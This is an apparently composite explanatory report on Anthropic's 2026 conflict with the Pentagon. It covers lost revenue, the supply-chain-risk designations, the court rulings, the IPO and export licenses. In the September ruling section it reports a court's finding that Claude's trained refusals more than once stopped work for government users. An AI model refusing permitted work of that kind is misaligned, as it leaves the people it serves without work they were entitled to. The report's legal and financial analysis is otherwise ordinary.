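The government can end most of its contracts at any time, because ordinary federal contracts contain a termination-for-convenience clause that lets an agency stop the work without accusing the contractor of any failure. The agency pays for work already done and for the reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. A private customer who ended a long contract early might owe that profit as damages. To act faster, an agency can issue a stop-work order, which usually pauses a contract for up to 90 days while officials decide what to do. Anthropic cited the rules for both in its D.C. Circuit brief. Other transaction agreements fall outside these rules and set their own terms for ending early.

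### What Anthropic's rivals hold

The four contract ceilings were equal, but the companies' positions soon diverged. OpenAI reportedly finalized a deal for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's ultimatum expired. An amended contract dated the same day allows the Pentagon to place OpenAI engineers with combat commands. The government completely blacked out a section titled "System Oversight" before releasing the contract. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on Google and xAI, though it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. OpenAI told the outlet that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, OpenAI obtained terms that sound close to the ones Anthropic lost its contract over, but outsiders cannot compare the wording.

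In May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with seven companies. DW listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had bought xAI earlier in the year) and Reflection, a startup that makes openly available models. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, and an official said some of the companies had yet to sign formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald. The dollar value of the business Anthropic gave up by refusing is therefore not public.

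For some of these companies, the AI agreement is a small part of what they sell to the military. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion in Pentagon money earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine companies that had recently received awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned large stakes in companies that had. If spent to their limits, the four July 2025 agreements would total $400 million a year, about 7% of that sum.

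A company with a lot of other federal business risks losing more than its AI contract if it refuses a government demand. SpaceX told investors in its IPO filing that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business. An xAI executive who wanted to refuse a Pentagon demand would now have to consider SpaceX's rocket launches as well. Losing $100 million a year would barely affect Google's parent, which has hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue, but it also sells cloud services to the government. Anthropic sold the government little apart from Claude, so it had less other business to lose by refusing.

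### The civilian agencies' cut-off

After Trump's post, many civilian agencies besides the General Services Administration and the Treasury moved to cut off Anthropic's products. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff that it would disable Claude. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from a website so that nobody could see or use it. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products. By early March, several offices of the Commerce Department had removed the products, and NASA had ended at least some access to them.

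Anthropic lost little immediate income from most of this because it charged so little. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, went further by sending Anthropic stop-work orders and telling its own teams to pause any work it funded that used an Anthropic model. Such an order affects contractors as well as civil servants, and gives contractors a reason to choose a different model for their next project.

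One Anthropic partner, whose contract with the company was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The agency has nothing to do with weapons or intelligence. Hegseth's designation did not cover it, so the partner's only basis for the switch was the president's post.

Lin's March 26 injunction lifted the order behind the cut-off but did not automatically restore Anthropic's government business. It restored everyone's legal position from before the posts, and agencies could still take any lawful step that had been open to them then, including staying with another model they had already moved to. Some agencies did return, and by mid-April news outlets reported that NASA was starting to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

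### Three rings of revenue

The government can threaten three sources of Anthropic's revenue. The most direct is Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. The second is what defense contractors spend on Claude for their military work. The third is everything else that companies with Pentagon business buy from Anthropic, such as a manufacturer's customer-service chatbot or a bank's coding tools.

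To estimate Anthropic's total revenue when the dispute broke out, the worked example uses its annual run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate had passed $19 billion in early March, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of that. Anthropic has not published the size of the other two rings, so the table assumes that contractors' military work made up 5% of Anthropic's revenue and their other business 40%.

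| Ring | Yearly revenue | Share lost | Loss | Loss as share of $19 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Pentagon agreement | $100 million (the ceiling) | All | $100 million | 0.5% |
| Contractors' military work | $950 million (assumed) | Half to all | $475–950 million | 2.5–5% |
| Other business with Pentagon suppliers | $7.6 billion (assumed) | A quarter to all | $1.9–7.6 billion | 10–40% |

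The losses add up to between $2.5 billion and $8.7 billion a year. These totals are only illustrative because two of the three sizes are guesses, but contractors' purchases unrelated to military work account for most of the loss under almost any plausible guess. If contractors' military work were twice as large, the worst case would grow by less than $1 billion. The Pentagon therefore exerts little pressure by canceling its own agreement, which would cost the company half a percent of its revenue. It exerts far more through a secondary boycott, because frightening its suppliers out of unrelated purchases could bring the loss close to half the company's revenue.

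As Anthropic grew, the share of its revenue that the Pentagon agreement could have supplied fell. At the end of 2025, when the company's run rate was $9 billion, that share was just over 1%. By the middle of 2026, the run rate was $47 billion and the share was 0.2%. The share of revenue from companies that sell to the military does not shrink in this way, because much of Anthropic's growth came from large companies, and many large companies sell something to the military.

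The table's worst case does not include the loss of Anthropic's suppliers. Hegseth's boycott covered selling to Anthropic as well as buying from it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the company might not remain viable in the United States if every federal supplier, including the big cloud providers, had to prove it had no exposure to Anthropic. Anthropic runs its models on computers rented from such companies. Without them it could not serve even customers with no military business, and its losses would extend well past the outer ring.

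### What Anthropic told the court

The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the main claims from a forecast that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave the district court in March. He said that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone was at risk, and that revenue from defense contractors and other clients that depended on the Pentagon could fall by 50 to 100%. Across the whole business, he estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Rao said the damage would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the actions stood, and that investors might lose confidence and charge Anthropic more for capital.

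The direct agreement is worth no more than $100 million a year, so it cannot account for the first figure, hundreds of millions in 2026. Rao must have been counting sales through partners, or new Pentagon business that Anthropic expected to win. Rao wrote that the larger forecast, of "multiple billions," took account of how likely each customer was to "take a maximal reading" of the government's actions. This means Anthropic expected some customers to obey the broadest version of the boycott even where the law did not require it.

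By then, Anthropic could document more modest harm. It had received inquiries from more than a hundred enterprise customers, who expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it, and investors had raised similar concerns. The partner with the Food and Drug Administration contract had already switched. Inquiries do not necessarily lead to cancellations, but the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun to review their reliance on Claude and that many were looking for a way to end it.

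Others made larger forecasts. On the day of the injunction, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted unnamed insiders who expected a continued blacklisting to cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. The forecast might be right if federal spending on AI grows quickly enough, but those contracts did not yet exist, so a company deciding whether to refuse the government would have to discount it heavily.

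### What happened to revenue

Anthropic's revenue rose sharply after the refusal. It took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to reporting collected in *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction of the company's finances by the investor site Augment. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That growth rate implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. The company had told investors to expect $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic therefore took in roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while nine months of the Pentagon agreement would have added at most $75 million.

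The number of customers spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February and passed 1,000, according to company figures reported by Quartz. If fear of the Pentagon drove some large customers away, the company gained many more than it lost.

These results do not disprove Rao's forecast, however. If the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion over those nine months, the company would have earned about $36 billion without the dispute, and its actual revenue would still have more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. A loss of several billion dollars is hard to see in the totals of a company growing this fast, and we cannot observe what Anthropic would have earned if it had signed the contract.

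Mowshowitz offered several explanations for the slower growth in the third quarter: users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, a rival model from OpenAI was impressive, and Anthropic's data-retention terms put some customers off its most capable model. There were also claims that demand dips in the summer. All of these would affect many more customers than the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude did, so they are likelier causes. The exclusion could still have had a small, delayed effect, since the deadline for contractors to remove Claude fell on September 2.

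### What investors did

Investors were alarmed at first. Three days after the posts, *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (Axios, 2026) warned that the fallout could become an "existential moment" for American AI companies and their investors. Venture capitalists had traditionally avoided startups that depended on the government because politics made the returns too hard to predict. Many had recently dropped that caution, and the article suggested that this was now hurting them.

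Anthropic was valued at $380 billion when the dispute began, and it later raised $65 billion in a private funding round at a valuation of $965 billion. By late October, according to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of it. Its operations had also generated cash in the first half of the year. It can therefore go without a Pentagon agreement almost indefinitely and pay for as many years of litigation as the courts require.

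Anthropic then went public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. Two days later the company listed on Nasdaq at $83, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the stock closed at just over $97, on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows. At that price the company was worth roughly $1.7 trillion, more than four times its value in March.

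Investors knew about the dispute when they bought shares. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic eight weeks before the listing, and the prospectus listed the conflict among the company's risks. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the federal ban and the designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that the government's attitude could harm relations with commercial customers and partners. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers thought these losses were.

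The prospectus also cited the June order in which the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched them off for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions. By then, Roytburg (2026) had identified the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a problem for the stock offering in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. A shutdown is a more serious threat to investors than a canceled contract because it can interrupt nearly all of the company's sales at once.

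Going public could bring in shareholders who push Anthropic to settle because they value the Pentagon's business more than the two restrictions. They can sell their stock, but they cannot outvote the founders. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in Anthropic generally chooses a majority of the board. At a rival with ordinary voting rules, a falling share price might force the board to give in much sooner.

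### Why the full boycott remains untested

Anthropic's results since March reflect much milder penalties than those Trump and Hegseth announced. The boycott stood for 27 days before Lin blocked it. In that time most customers could do little more than consult their lawyers, since a large company needs months to replace a model and many contracts renew only once a year. The formal letters had also narrowed the designation within a week, as Anthropic told its customers. The government appealed the injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay, so the order remained in force.

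Anthropic lost its direct agreement and some of its contractors' military work, because the Section 4713 exclusion stayed in effect. It kept most of the outer ring in the table. Its revenue is good evidence that a frontier AI company can survive the loss of the two inner rings. Rao's forecast of "multiple billions" assumed that all of the government's actions would stand, but not all of them did.

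The November share price has the same limitation. When investors bought shares that month, Anthropic's customers were free to deal with it, and the investors may also have expected it to settle with the administration. The price they paid is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would be worth if a court had let the boycott continue.

Another company might have to wait longer for a ruling. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's other case. If the boycott had lasted that long and every Pentagon supplier had obeyed it, it would have cost Anthropic about $4.7 billion in the table's worst scenario. The reserves Anthropic reported in October would have covered that many times over, but a younger company with reserves of a few billion dollars could not have paid it. If the cloud providers had obeyed the boycott too, money would not have replaced the computers Anthropic rented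 from them.

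## Supply-chain-risk designations and what the courts have allowed

Hegseth's secondary boycott ended within a month because no statute authorized it. His exclusion of Claude from Pentagon work has lasted because he relied on Section 4713, which two of the three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel read broadly. On the same day, he designated Anthropic under Section 3252 for largely the same reasons, and Lin set that designation aside. The results differ partly because the laws are worded differently and partly because the judges disagreed about why Hegseth acted.

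### The two statutes side by side

The table compares Section 3252, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California described it in August, with Section 4713, as the D.C. Circuit described it in its September opinion.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology products that agencies use |
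| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts that count | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
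| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards in urgent cases |
| Scope of exclusion | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | The agency's contracts, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
| Reviewing court | District court | D.C. Circuit only |

Both definitions of a supply-chain risk list hostile acts and end with a catch-all. The catch-all in Section 3252 is "subvert", which implies hostility. The one in Section 4713 is "manipulate", which can mean deceptive tampering or skilled handling. Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended on which meaning Congress intended.

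The laws also guard against mistakes differently. Under Section 4713, an agency normally has to hear from the supplier first. Under Section 3252, the targeted company gets no notice or chance to respond, as Lawfare pointed out early in the dispute. Lin thought Congress omitted this step because it expected the targets to be foreign agents and other hostile groups, who generally lack due process rights. Congress relied instead on checks inside the government. The secretary has to consult procurement officials, then tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

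Neither law covers a contractor's unrelated business. Section 4713 applies to subcontracts only where the supplier helps perform work for the agency. The rules under Section 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract", so a shipbuilder's payroll software would normally be exempt. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) says that even after an exclusion order under the 2018 act, contractors could still use Anthropic's products for purposes unrelated to their federal work.

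Government lawyers accepted these limits in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports their statements that the Section 3252 designation let Pentagon contractors keep using Claude for commercial customers and other agencies. Contractors could also use it, under a general license, to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The Section 4713 exclusion does restrict that use, because it bars Claude from work on Pentagon contracts. Losing the Section 3252 designation therefore made little practical difference to the Pentagon, as long as it kept the Section 4713 exclusion.

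### The March injunction

In California, Anthropic challenged the two social media posts and the Section 3252 designation together. Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 after finding, as the law required, that Anthropic would probably win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. In the ruling, reproduced on the website LessWrong as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she wrote that the Pentagon had "flouted procedural safeguards required by Congress".

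The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision, and it agreed, so no appeals court had reviewed Lin's reasoning when she gave her final judgment on August 27. She decided the case by summary judgment, which a judge can grant without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute.

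### The retaliation test

A company that brings a First Amendment retaliation claim has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. If it shows all three, the government has to prove that it would have done the same thing even without the speech, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

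The government argued that Anthropic's First Amendment claim failed at the start because negotiating a contract is not speech. Lin disagreed, relying partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 Supreme Court decision. The NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its gun advocacy. The regulator answered that she had dealt only with business practices, but the Court let the claim proceed. Lin cited the case to show that officials cannot avoid the First Amendment just by targeting a speaker's business relationships.

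*Vullo* would also help a company facing a secondary boycott, because the NRA complained about pressure on the companies it depended on. It helps less if officials only stop buying from a critic, since they have not threatened anyone else.

The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage speech, so the deciding question was its motive. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon change vendors. She also thought it made little sense to announce a punishment on social media before making the legally required findings, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

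The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin pointed out that the same restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, Lin reasoned, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign could not explain the penalties.

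Her finding on motive is open to challenge, however. Amodei's February 26 statement both announced the refusal and criticized the demand, so the penalties that followed a day later could have been a response to either. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days before that statement, although newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had already questioned in March whether the government was retaliating against speech at all.

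### Why Lin treated the penalties as sovereign

The government has more freedom to respond to speech when managing its own staff and suppliers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had fired a teacher for a letter to a newspaper criticizing how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court told judges to weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler had lost his contract after criticizing the county's commissioners. The Court applied the same test to contractors.

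If the *Pickering* test had applied, the Pentagon could have argued that its need to trust a supplier outweighed the supplier's interest in speaking to the press. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had used its sovereign power rather than its contractual power. The government-wide ban and the boycott went much further than the actions in the earlier cases, where officials had only ended a contract, refused to award one or stopped patronizing a business.

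Two concessions by the government made this conclusion easier to reach. After the July 30 hearing on both sides' requests for judgment, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin wrote that the government's lawyer had accepted that *Pickering* does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts, and that she should consider the measures as a whole. The boycott, which the government no longer defended, therefore counted against the designation it still defended. On its own, the Section 3252 designation looks more like a purchasing decision, because it covered only Pentagon purchases for national security systems.

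Lin also applied *Pickering* in case she was wrong, and Anthropic still won. She found the measures far broader than a hypothetical risk of sabotage could justify. The government's conduct also contradicted its stated fear, since it had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and later discussed using Mythos. An appeals court would have to reject this analysis as well to reverse her on this claim.

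At the hearing, Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment by ending a supplier's contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that existing law had already settled the question against the government.

### Due process and the "adversary"

Under a rule known as "stigma-plus", a company is entitled to a hearing over damage to its reputation only if it also loses something to which it had a legal right. Lin cited a 1971 Supreme Court case in which officials had publicly named a woman as an excessive drinker and barred shops from selling her liquor. Anthropic had suffered both kinds of harm, because the government had labeled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

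The closest precedent was *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, on August 18. The case concerned the Pentagon's listing of a lidar maker as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, without a specific reason for urgency, the government had to notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the listing. Lin saw no reason to give an American AI developer less protection.

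She thought a hearing could have changed the result, because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that the company could disable Claude after installation. The government's remaining concern was about future versions, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. The Pentagon therefore had time to hear from Anthropic first.

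The designation also did not meet the requirements of Section 3252 itself. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin concluded that Congress was concerned with covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Even with great deference to the Pentagon, she found no stated reason to suspect that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a system.

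The internal checks had failed too. Hegseth asserted that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record discussed one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees left out the explanation that Congress required. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael's account of the risk also changed. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, but a week later he described only the risk from new versions.

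### What the judgment leaves the Pentagon free to do

Lin canceled the designation and said she would issue a permanent injunction. She refused the government's request to delay it for seven days. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies on the claim that they had imposed unauthorized sanctions, because they had taken only interim steps.

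The Pentagon keeps its ordinary powers as a buyer and could also begin debarment. Lin pointed to a rule that generally stops contractors from giving a debarred company subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include a standard Claude subscription. This somewhat supports the Pentagon's argument that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

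Correcting the procedural errors would probably not save the Section 3252 designation, because Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition. In *Hesai*, where the only errors were procedural, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the listing in place. A company that proves only that it had no chance to respond may therefore win its case but stay on the list while officials repeat the process.

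Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after the judgment that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses to intervene early

On March 11 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the case continued. On April 8, thirteen days after Lin's injunction, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused in an unsigned order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. When courts weigh these harms, a company that refuses the military in wartime is likely to lose, even if it has a good case.

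The panel seemed divided at the May 19 argument. Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box". Henderson strongly criticized Hegseth's decision.

Two days later the judges ordered more briefs. Anthropic then received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration, and the decision left the exclusion in force. The court combined a second petition with the first in June, and the last brief arrived on August 3. The judges had promised to move quickly, but these extra rounds took up much of the summer.

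### The September ruling

Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, which Rao joined. He began by noting that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

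Lin had drawn a different conclusion from much of the same history, noting that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model and that Amodei had not objected to the operation. Katsas considered whether the Pentagon could rely on Claude, while Lin looked for signs that Anthropic might secretly sabotage it.

Anthropic argued that a supply-chain risk under Section 4713 requires a bad motive. According to CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, the majority rejected this argument, writing that the statute concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer manipulates a model by training it to refuse a task, and denies its use when the model refuses.

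The statute's text gives this reading some support. Congress attached the word "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older law, with very similar wording, said "an adversary". That change looks deliberate. But the majority's definitions cover much ordinary business. For example, a software company that limits what each user can open also controls its product and declines some uses. If nearly every vendor fits the definition, the main protection left is the requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security, and the majority said judges should defer to the Pentagon on that question.

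The majority also rejected the complaint that Hegseth had not given Anthropic advance notice. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object. The majority treated any failure to do so earlier as harmless error, meaning a mistake that did not affect the outcome.

Anthropic (2026) told the court that it received the notice on March 4 but did not get the determination until March 19, ten days after it sued. The harmless-error rule favors officials who have clearly made up their minds, since they can say that no reply would have persuaded them. Lin had rejected that argument under Section 3252, writing that Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more about how Claude works.

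On the First Amendment, Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because the company supported more AI regulation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) treats this distinction as the core of the holding. The distinction is convincing for Amodei's general advocacy, which long predated the dispute, but less so for the public criticism of the Pentagon's demand, which Michael's memorandum gave as one reason the risk had increased.

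### Henderson's dissent

Henderson concluded that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under Section 4713. From its wording and legislative history, she argued that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. (The case summary from Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse states her position backwards, saying she thought the company did fall within the definition.)

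She also objected that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation, as CCIA quotes her. An open disagreement about a contract would then be enough to trigger a law against sabotage.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better and explains why the list begins with sabotage. Its weakness is that Congress could have repeated the word "adversary" and chose not to.

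### Do the rulings conflict?

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, because an open refusal might be a risk from "any person" without making the company "an adversary". Lin also reviewed the president's ban and the boycott, which were not before the D.C. Circuit.

The two courts' constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. The same official made both designations on the same day, largely on the basis of the same memorandum, but the courts disagreed about why. Lin found that public criticism was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit majority attributed the exclusion to the refusal. Differences in the statutes' wording cannot explain that disagreement. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a hearing beforehand, whereas the majority accepted one afterwards.

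Neither ruling overrides the other. Lin's court must follow the Ninth Circuit and the Supreme Court, but it can treat the D.C. Circuit's opinion as merely persuasive. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under Section 4713, but it cannot enforce the Section 3252 designation or the boycott. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin on the constitutional questions, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the dispute.

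### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider its decision or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, earlier D.C. Circuit rulings and Lin's judgment, according to Bot Mutiny. *Hesai* is an obvious problem for the majority because the same court had required advance notice in that case only five weeks earlier.

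The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote about it on November 20, and no decision had been reported by early December. Granting a rehearing would ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment but would not lift the exclusion, which took effect in March and which the court has never suspended. To lift it, Anthropic would need a separate order or a final win. If the full court refuses to rehear the case, the company can still ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

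### What a company can refuse now

A company can still reject a Pentagon contract term without breaking any law, but the Pentagon can then stop buying from it. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon may also be able to remove the company's product from other contractors' military work immediately, with a hearing only afterwards. The company could not defend itself by showing that it was loyal and had good intentions.

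Signing the all-lawful-uses term would reduce this risk in practice, because officials would have less reason to use the power against the company, but would not fully remove it. Frontier AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and the majority's definition of "manipulate" covers that training whatever the contract permits. The Pentagon could therefore object later to how a model behaves, even if the company has accepted every term. Other agencies could try the same, since Section 4713 is available to any agency head.

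The risk to a company's other business is smaller, because neither statute covers that business. A company threatened with another boycott could cite Lin's judgment and *Vullo*, and might get an injunction within weeks, as Anthropic did. Quiet pressure on contractors would be harder to challenge.

The courts disagree about motive, so the risk of speaking publicly about a refusal remains uncertain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that the September decision could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon. But a public record can help a company in court. Lin relied heavily on what officials had said in response to Anthropic's statements. A company that refuses quietly may avoid provoking officials, but it would have less evidence of retaliation if they punished it anyway.

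Customers may also go further than the law requires. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. For a large contractor, using one model for military work and another for everything else may cost more than dropping Claude. The Pentagon's lawful exclusion could then take away some of the business that Lin's ruling against the boycott was meant to protect.

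## Export licenses for chips and overseas data centers

Anthropic could challenge its supply-chain-risk designations because Congress had set conditions for them and let courts check whether those conditions were met. A company that is denied an export license has far fewer legal grounds for a challenge. An export license is permission from the Commerce Department to send controlled goods, such as advanced AI chips, to a given country or buyer. Frontier AI companies seldom apply for one because they mostly use chips that other companies own, and a chip installed in the United States needs no license. Chip licenses therefore affect them mainly through their foreign sites and their cloud providers. But in June 2026, Commerce used the same export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

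### How a company gets a license

The exporter of AI chips is usually the chip or server maker, or a cloud provider equipping its own data center abroad. It determines how the rules classify the product, then checks whether the destination, buyer or planned use requires a license. If so, it applies online to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, listing the goods, their quantity and purpose, and everyone who will receive or use them.

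A 1995 executive order sets the timetable for reviewing export license applications. Commerce has nine days to refer an application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides, and a department that objects can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days. But time spent waiting for more information or for assurances from a foreign government doesn't count toward these limits, so an application can remain pending for months without being denied.

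Commerce can attach conditions to a license, such as a limit on the number of chips, security measures at the site or regular reports. It can also notify a single company, through an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce does not publish the letters, though broader public restrictions often follow.

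The officials who run this process do not always make the policy. In a November 2026 press release, the Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its new chip rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*).

### Why courts seldom intervene

Companies usually challenge federal agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge cancel a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from that law's requirements for rulemaking and court review, with narrow exceptions. Congress had long treated export controls this way. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control statute to exempt Commerce from this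 kind of review.

Commerce can therefore change its chip rules immediately, without first asking for public comment, and a company that is denied a license cannot challenge the denial in court as unreasonable. The company can still argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument rarely works. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Chinese textile maker that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist, because the company could not show that Commerce had violated a clear command in the statute.

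A company could still bring a retaliation claim over a license, because the claim rests on the Constitution. Retaliation would be harder to prove than it was for Anthropic in Lin's court, where the president and the secretary of defense had announced their reasons on social media. Commerce keeps license applications confidential, and officials can cite classified intelligence or leave an application pending. The AI company also may not be the applicant. If Commerce stalled a shipment of Nvidia chips to punish one of Nvidia's customers, Nvidia would have the clearest grounds to sue, but suing could put its many other licenses at risk.

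### The chip rules in December 2026

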